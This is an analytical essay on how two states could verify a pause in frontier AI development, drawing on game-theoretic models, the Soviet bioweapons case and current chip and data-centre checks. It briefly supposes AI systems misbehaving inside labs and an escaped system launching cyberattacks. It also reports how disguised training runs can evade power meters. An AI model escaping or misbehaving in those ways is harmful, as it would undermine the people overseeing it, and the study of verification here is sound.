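Two rational firms may race forever if news that one has stopped reaches the other at a rate below rα/(λ − α + β). The discount rate r is 0.1 and the hazard λ is 1, while α (0.5) and β (0.25) measure how a firm's own capability and its rival's affect its profit, as in the pacing model. With these values, the minimum rate is 1/15, or an average lag of 15 units of time. At that lag, the rival would learn of a stop before a disaster only about one time in 16. News this slow can be enough because stopping is worth much more than racing and each firm knows that the other is rational.

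When each firm learns sooner that its rival has stopped, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second. The second firm to stop gains some extra capability and doesn't have to wait for its rival to notice that it has stopped. So both may hold out for a while, each hoping the other stops first. A shorter lag reduces the gain from stopping second but not the danger of holding out, so the expected delay is short when detection is fast enough.

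### Why faster detection can undo an agreement

Two governments are rarely certain that they are dealing with a rational rival. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops. With an average lag of two units of time, their formulas give three zones of trust:

- If a firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9 percent, nobody ever stops and disaster is certain.
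- Between about 9 and 17 percent, two rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever. Neither would stop first and wait for the other to follow.
- Above about 17 percent, a rational firm would stop first if it thought its rival was holding out. At 50 percent confidence, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

These percentages are low because the race in the example is extremely dangerous. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, no agreement is possible below about 38 percent.

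Faster detection doesn't always help. The next table gives the value of each course of action to a firm that thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational. The first two columns of values assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date.

| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for news that the rival stopped | Stop first and hope | Both race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
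| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | They can stop together |
| 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 1.18 | Nobody stops |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | One may stop first |

With a lag of 3.3, a firm that waits for news that its rival has stopped remains in danger long after the rival stops, so it does better to stop on the agreed date. With a lag of 1.25, waiting adds little time in danger, so each firm would rather keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, and neither stops. With a lag of 0.5, waiting is even more attractive, but a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, which makes stopping first just worthwhile.

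The agreement comes back in a weaker form. With a lag of 0.5, the model guarantees only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 90 percent. Instant detection would lower this limit to about 30 percent, and lowering it further would require more trust.

For two states, this is more a reason to fit the form of a pause to the speed of detection than a reason to avoid monitoring. If detection is slow, they should stop on the same date. If it is fast, each will want to see the other stop first, so instead of relying on a common date, they would do better to agree in advance on which side stops first and how soon the other must follow.

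Stopping is permanent in this model, so going first is riskier than in a real pause, where a state could restart if its rival failed to follow. The prospect of a restart would also discourage the rival from waiting. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could support stopping earlier or later than in their model. But a state that is able to restart could do so in secret, so early news that it had stopped would be much less reassuring.

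### Secret research by the laggard

Some breaches may never be detected. Stafford and Trager test whether their bargain, in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard stays out of the race, can hold when one side can't monitor the other at all.

In the first extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It keeps receiving the leader's older knowledge, so it never falls further behind than it was at the start, and it may reach the breakthrough first. But it can't use its secret discoveries without revealing them, so they earn nothing until it races openly. It also has to pay for the research, and the research may cause an accident or other failure. The leader would correctly take a failure as proof of secret research and stop sharing.

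The bargain can survive if the breakthrough is probably many periods away, or if failures are very likely or very harmful. The laggard would then have to run a long secret programme, with a growing chance of exposure, for a modest chance of winning. In some cases it would avoid secret research even if that research never caused a failure, because the leader already shares useful knowledge with it. In other cases the laggard gains from secret research, and a leader that expects this never agrees to share.

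Accidents can reveal a lot of secret research. If the research causes a visible failure in 10 percent of periods, it has a 35 percent chance of staying hidden for ten periods and a 12 percent chance for 20. But relying on accidents is an awkward way to enforce a safety agreement, because sharing safety methods can make secret work harder to discover as well as safer. If the leader's methods halved the laggard's failure rate, the chance of hiding for ten periods would rise to 60 percent.

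AI accidents may also reveal less than the model assumes. A foreign government would see no trace of a system misbehaving inside a closed laboratory, and could find it hard to link a cyberattack by an escaped system to the system's maker. The leader would learn most from large accidents, but those are the ones it wants to prevent.

Stafford and Trager think small-scale cheating may not matter much. A laggard that knows it can cheat a little may even be more willing to sign. Large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that the leader would probably notice. They still conclude that a real agreement will often need a way to detect it.

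### Hidden discoveries by the leader

In the second extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything. The original deal called for the leader to share a unit of knowledge after each discovery, so the leader could cheat by claiming to have discovered nothing. The extension instead uses a fixed schedule in which the leader shares one unit every K periods, and a missed delivery ends the deal.

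The laggard now needs to know only whether the delivery came, not what the leader is doing. This works in the model if the chance and value of each ordinary discovery are both moderate, and each discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. The leader could still be hiding recent advances, but the laggard loses less from that than it might seem, because it has already conceded the breakthrough and the leader can't earn much from an advance without using it openly.

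The delivery schedule has to fit the leader's pace of research. In the main example, the leader makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, or one every two and a half periods on average. If it starts two units ahead and has to deliver every two periods, it will eventually run out of discoveries that the laggard lacks. If it delivers every three periods, it still has about a 17 percent chance of running out, assuming that no breakthrough ends the race first. The laggard can't tell an unlucky leader from a dishonest one, so the deal collapses either way. Delivering less often reduces the risk of collapse, but it also lets the gap widen, and the leader may eventually stop caring whether the laggard races.

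In both extensions, only one side lacks information, so neither covers a laggard that researches in secret while the leader hides its discoveries. They show that the bargain can survive for some parameter values, but not that it usually does. A fixed schedule is still useful for real agreements, because a party can check whether something arrived on time without having to know what is happening inside its rival's laboratory.

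### Which promises can carry a condition

A bargain over AI safety can include three promises: to deliver safety help or information, to use the help received, and to slow down. These promises require very different kinds of monitoring.

Each side sees immediately whether a delivery has arrived, so it can safely make its next instalment depend on the rival's last one. It may not be able to tell whether the rival sent its best work, but it can respond to a missing or empty file within one round, before the rival has gained much.

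The leader can partly check whether the laggard uses a shared safeguard, by testing the laggard's public systems but not its secret ones. It can also offer help that requires the laggard's participation, such as testing new systems, and it will notice if the laggard stops submitting them. The leader has less need to enforce use than restraint, because the laggard also wants to avoid accidents. The exception is a safeguard that makes a system slower or less capable, which the laggard might accept and then quietly leave out.

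Slowing down is the hardest form of compliance to observe, and sharing can be made conditional on it only if a breach is likely to be detected within the limits worked out above. Otherwise, a leader that sends help in return for restraint is betting on the rival's honesty. Suppose a safety method is worth 2 to the leader if the laggard slows down, but leaves the leader 3 worse off if the laggard uses it to race more safely. The leader should send it only if it is more than 60 percent confident that the laggard will slow down. If it is wrong, it may never find out, and would then make the same mistake with the next method.

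When restraint cannot be observed, a designer should build the exchange around deliveries. The leader should share only methods it would be glad to have shared even if it later learned the laggard had never slowed down.

The two sides can also turn part of a promise of restraint into specific obligations to provide evidence. They could exchange dated records of how they used their chips, give notice of large training runs, and open named data centres to inspectors on request. A late record or a refused inspection is then itself a breach, though the response still has to allow for false alarms. A state could send false records, but they would have to agree with later records and with what its rival can observe from outside, such as electricity use, so the deception would become harder to maintain over time.

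A record of on-time reports can create too much confidence, though. A patient cheat would also file on time, so the record is only weak evidence of restraint.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons without giving anybody the right to inspect. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in November 1969. Britain then proposed a treaty that banned research on such weapons and allowed on-site inspections. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, just before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme.

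The programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Some of its plants could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to start. Western governments didn't learn its true scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. That was more than 14 years after the treaty came into force. In the running example, with rounds of a year, the bargain holds only if the lag is no more than four years.

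An accident had provided a clue much earlier, in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other governments had no right to visit and check, so the accident did not expose the breach immediately, as it would have in Stafford and Trager's model. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that US intelligence on the programme was meagre and often dubious in the 1970s, and only somewhat better in the 1980s.

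The programme continued after it was discovered. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government up to 15 times. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it. Leitenberg describes this as Gorbachev's weakest period in office, and the two governments probably didn't want to weaken him further. They also had no equivalent weapons programme to restart. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who had run it in their posts.

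Without inspections, it is also hard for a state to prove that it is complying. After ending its biological weapons programme, the United States continued for a time to feed the Soviet Union false reports that the work was still going on. The Federation of American Scientists summary suggests that this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the reports did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. His account is more persuasive about the decision, but the reports could still have strengthened the belief. Soviet intelligence never found an American programme, and the treaty gave Moscow no way to confirm that there wasn't one.

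The case is strong evidence that a major power can hide a very large violation of an uninspected ban for many years, even one involving tens of thousands of people. AI work could also be hard to identify, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whichever system it is training. The case is much weaker evidence that conditional arrangements fail, because this treaty was hardly conditional. The United States had given up its weapons before the treaty negotiations ended, and it offered no continuing benefit that the Soviet Union would lose by cheating. The case also doesn't show that states always break promises nobody can check. The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 had no inspections either, and both sides carried out much of what they had announced.

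Inspections might not have solved the problem either. In September 1992 Russia agreed to give American and British visitors access to its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. According to Leitenberg, the three main military sites were still closed to visitors in 2014. But the refusal was visible, so the other governments could have penalized Russia for it.

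Western governments had more success at the sites that accepted their money. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, which gave them access to the buildings and good assurance that the work there had become legitimate. They learned nothing this way about the military sites, which had not accepted the same arrangement. If an AI leader offered safety help that its own staff had to deliver and maintain on site, it could likewise expect a fairly clear view of the laboratories that accepted the help and hardly any view of the rest.

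## Deciding how much verification to buy and how long the terms can last

Staff sent to maintain a safety method inside a rival's laboratory may also learn which military agencies use the building, how its security works and what its researchers plan to try next. Even a laggard that has kept every promise could therefore have good reason to refuse them entry.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is how much inspectors would learn. States often refuse inspections for this reason. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state that wants to prove its honesty could let inspectors look wherever they like.

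### When openness is dangerous

In their model, state A watches state B, which has promised not to arm. B must be open enough that A would probably catch it cheating. But if B is too open, A will gain more from using what it has learned to attack or arm more effectively than from keeping the deal. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Because inspections also reveal other things, there may be no level of openness that is both informative enough for A and safe enough for B.

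In the keep-or-break game with a grim trigger and an effective discount factor of 0.855, A needs at least a 17 percent chance per round of detecting a breach by B. Suppose A could also use what its inspectors learn to break the bargain itself, getting 5 at once and then x in each round of the race that follows. Keeping the bargain is worth 20.7, so A keeps it only if x is no more than about 2.7. Without inspections, x is 1. If each ten percentage points of detection add 0.5 to x, any detection rate from 17 to 33 percent works. If they add 1.5, A would break the bargain at any detection rate above 11 percent, so no rate that is high enough to meet the 17 percent minimum works.

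Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. The country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. A thorough inspection of that office would have shown how to get past his guards. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

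Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in plain sight, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The most useful case for a designer is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round of talks, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two countries could then agree, partly because the inspections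 revealed less, though the Soviet leadership had also changed.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the problem has mattered. But Coe and Vaynman chose their cases instead of sampling failed negotiations, so the cases don't show how often the problem was the deciding obstacle. A government that doesn't want a deal can also use secrecy as an excuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the technical problem of checking it matters. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make an agreement possible.

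### What checks on AI would expose

AI looks like a hard case for arms control. Katzke and Futerman apply the argument to AI and explain that inspections must be more intrusive when a forbidden activity closely resembles permitted ones, and that inspections reveal more secrets when the technology is part of many other activities. Both conditions apply to a data centre that serves banks, laboratories and an intelligence agency. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general will probably fail, but that limits on developing superintelligence could still succeed.

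Some checks expose much less than others. Counting chips reveals roughly how much computing a state could do. At the other extreme, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checks that would leave a state very few AI secrets. Inspectors would read the code for training runs, and software would scan what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer.

A neutral inspector could in principle report only whether a state was complying, but rivals would find it hard to trust one, especially since the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq for spying. Cryptography may work better. Lawfare describes techniques that let one state run an agreed test on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. These would serve the same purpose for AI as the missile sensor did in 1987, if both sides could trust the computers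 that run the test.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring is free but can harm a country's security through what it reveals. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes the opposite, that monitoring uses up money, staff and equipment but does not harm security. Its model shows how much monitoring two countries need during a pause in AI development and how long they would be willing to pay for it.

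A leader and a laggard agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing their safety research. If the laggard secretly starts again, the leader has to find out and restart before the laggard catches up. The response window is the laggard's catch-up time minus the leader's restart time, and the main example assumes the leader can restart immediately. At first the laggard needs 12 months to close the leader's six-month lead, because 81 percent of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to learn as it approaches a leader that has stopped.

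Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Inspectors discover a breakout at a rate of m per month, so the chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). A state that breaks out can therefore expect 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). Keeping to the pause is at least as good when

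mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, inspectors take 31 months on average to discover a breakout and have only a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a failed cheat loses 1.5, while a successful one gains only 0.7.

Each country must also prefer the monitored pause to a race. Before accounting for monitoring, the pause is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country. Each unit of m reduces that advantage by 27, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Monitoring at that rate deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

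### Why time runs out

Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. A laggard that breaks out later starts with the same AI and more computing power, so it catches up faster.

| Month of the pause | Laggard's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
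| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so both countries prefer the pause at month 18 but not at month 24. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the countries can sustain the pause. More monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost more than the countries gain from the pause.

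Halving the cost of monitoring extends the last date to month 31.8. After that, the planned restart at month 36 would come before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost rules out the pause from the start. The last date falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

Closely matched rivals have less time. A laggard six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The pause could never start at the original price of monitoring, but it could at half that price.

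Giving away secrets would act much like a higher price for monitoring. In this example, the pause can start only if a unit of monitoring costs no more than 47, so it would fail immediately if each country valued its lost secrets at more than about three-quarters of its monitoring bill.

Deterring a breakout is also a much weaker goal than stopping one. With just enough monitoring to deter a breakout, one attempted at the start of the pause would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent the most they were willing to, it would succeed 51 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring as either would buy. Deterrence should therefore not reassure a government that thinks its rival might break out even against the rival's own interests.

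### Why matched safety research buys time

The two countries could agree that the laggard will do as much safety research as the leader while both comply, and have inspectors check this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation of a full 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of 32 percent. The game assumes a 10 percent risk under the pause, which the same proportional cut would lower to 6.8 percent.

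Each country's payoff from the pause then rises from 2.5 to 2.6. The payoffs from racing and breaking out stay the same, because the laggard returns to its own safety programme if the deal fails. A breakout is therefore less tempting, and the required value of mw falls from 0.383 to about 0.32. Each country also gains more from the pause, so it is willing to pay for more monitoring. Together these changes let the two countries sustain the pause with less warning, reducing the critical window from 6.89 to 5.44 months. The laggard can still catch up just as fast as before, but its catch-up time doesn't fall to 5.44 months until month 25.5.

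Checking the safety research will cost something too. The extra time disappears if it raises the price of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

The result also depends on the safety benefit ending with the deal, but a state keeps any method it has learned. Under Gan's formulas, if the research also made racing and breaking out about 9 percent less likely to end in catastrophe, the extra time would disappear. If it cut those risks by 32 percent too, the critical window would rise to 12.6 months and the pause could never start. This is another reason to prefer help that needs constant renewal to a one-time transfer of methods.

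### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The main example assumes that the laggard always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks as compute grows, the last date could be as early as month 12.4. In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the game covers one review at a time, so it leaves out any effect of past or future reviews.

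The game treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat. But if the leader never notices a breakout and restarts on schedule, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. A laggard would therefore need some way to benefit from a temporary lead.

The results also change when Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the simulation, where a race from the start has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather wait than race in response to a breakout, so its threat to race isn't credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be credible, and the countries can sustain the pause from then until month 10.4. An agreement may therefore need other protection at the beginning, when both sides are most afraid of racing.

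The direction of the effect is much more reliable than the dates. As long as the laggard's compute grows while no one's AI improves, the laggard needs less time to catch up.

### What states can check now

The table shows how far the main methods had developed by late 2026.

| To check | Already in use | Tested | Only proposed or under development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | On-site counts and ownership records | | Location checks by signal delay, tracking from factory to data centre |
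| Data centres | Satellite images and public records | Automatic recognition in satellite images | Permanent inspectors from a rival state |
| Training runs | | Power meters, software that classifies workloads | Recording network traffic, rerunning samples of the work |
| Evaluations | Testing of a rival company's public models | | Proof that the model in use is the one that passed |
| Use of a safety method | | | Proof that training followed agreed code |

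Inspectors can already count the chips they are allowed to see. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection as an established way to enforce export controls. It also describes a less invasive method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server, though this method is not yet used for export controls. States could test both methods while enforcing export controls, before relying on them in a treaty.

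Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

Large data centres can be spotted from space by their cooling equipment. In one test, software recognised every facility above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out that a state actively hiding its sites could conceal some with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor clusters equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, which are far too small to find by satellite. *Mechanisms to Verify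 International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that progress in distributed training may let states combine small clusters for large training runs.

Checks on training runs have improved quickly. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that software could recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when data centres cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against disguised training. By October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had tested a power meter against several disguises. The meter looks for the regular rhythm that training produces in the power use of a data centre whose operator claims to run only finished models. It catches most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise still evades it about one time in seven over that period, but needs 93 percent more compute to get the same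 result.

That is far faster than the one discovery in 31 months that Gan's example requires at the start, but it helps only at sites with a meter. A state that wanted to cheat would use chips its rival didn't know about. Once both sides have meters at declared sites, they would probably gain more by looking for undeclared sites than by making the meters more accurate.

Other methods would give a fuller record at declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes examining random samples of such records on computers with no outside connection, which would limit the information inspectors could take away.

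Developers can already report their own test results, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. Two states would also need proof that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. Amodo, which makes monitoring hardware, lists this in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* among the claims that states may want to check. Another is that a training run follows agreed code and data. If a shared safety method was part of training, a leader could use that check to confirm that the laggard was applying it, though Amodo is still building the tools.

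Whistleblowers may be the quickest source of evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until the checks have been developed and tested much further.

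*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. States can already verify agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. This supports exchanging information first while building the equipment needed to verify a pause. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want it to.

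Waiting is also risky. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the option of restraint if AI chips spread among many small owners. It recommends keeping the chips in a few large data centres that customers use remotely.

The United States and China have not announced any agreement to use these methods on each other. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how even that understanding will work. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, call for research on verification methods that both countries can trust. Such research would be a modest first project for the two governments' AI dialogue.

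### Setting review dates and renewal terms

If two states do agree to a pause, they could use Gan's response windows to set the length of each term:

1. **Estimate both windows.** Each side estimates how long its rival would need to gain a decisive advantage in secret, and subtracts the time it would need to restart. The shorter window sets the limit.
2. **Keep each term shorter than that limit.** A breakout that begins after the term starts then can't succeed before the planned restart, even if nobody detects it.
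3. **Buy enough monitoring for the end of the term.** In Gan's example, the two countries need about 70 percent more at month 18 than at the start.
4. **Audit before renewing.** Inspectors count chips again, compare power records with declared work and examine any sites they have been unable to explain. Without this step, a cheat could carry a hidden advance into the next term.
5. **Decide before the term ends.** Three months before the end, each government states in writing whether it accepts the audit and will renew.

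The next table applies these steps to Gan's example. The laggard's times at months 9 and 16 are estimates from the earlier table. The leader's times assume that a secret advance is decisive once it equals the progress that 12 months of full-speed research would have made at the start.

| Term | Starts in month | Laggard's time to catch up | Leader's time to a decisive advance | Possible length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
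| First | 0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 9 months |
| Second | 9 | about 9.4 months | 8.1 months | 7 months |
| Third | 16 | about 7.6 months | 5.8 months | 5 months |

These terms add up to 21 months. A fourth would have to be shorter still, and governments would soon be negotiating almost continuously. To get longer terms, they could limit new AI chips as well as research. If neither side added compute, the windows wouldn't shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is feasible because only a few firms make the most advanced ones and their key components. But a limit would be expensive because it would also hold back ordinary commercial uses of AI.

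The pause should lapse unless both governments actively renew it. NIPP (2026), a critic of arms control, argues that Washington typically keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the process. Having to decide on renewal makes it harder for a government to ignore a bad audit. The two sides should also be free to renew as often as they like, because under a limit, such as New START's single extension, both would know in advance which term was the last.

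### Leaving without starting a race

Either state should be able to leave, but only after a notice period in which it keeps to the limits and keeps admitting inspectors. The notice period should last at least as long as the slower side needs to restart, perhaps two months, so that leaving first gives no head start, but it should be much shorter than the response window.

Coe and Vaynman model a more dangerous kind of exit, in which a state shuts out its monitors and then starts to arm. If a state refuses to admit any inspectors, the agreement could therefore treat this as an immediate exit, freeing the other side to restart without notice. A dispute about one building should instead go through the procedure for suspected breaches.

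Running research at full speed would be more dangerous after a pause than before it, because each side would have more compute. By month 21 of Gan's example, each country has about 11 times as much compute as at the start. If research gets the same share of that compute, it runs more than three times as fast. To resume at the original pace, each side would have to cut research's share from 50 percent to about 4 percent. The agreement could cap the share at that level for the first few months after an exit and then raise the cap in steps.

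Inspections and data exchanges should continue during those months under a separate agreement that the exit doesn't cancel, so that each side can see whether the other is restarting at the agreed pace. A state determined to race would ignore that limit, but one leaving for another reason, such as a change of government or a dispute over costs, could show its rival that it wasn't attempting a breakout.
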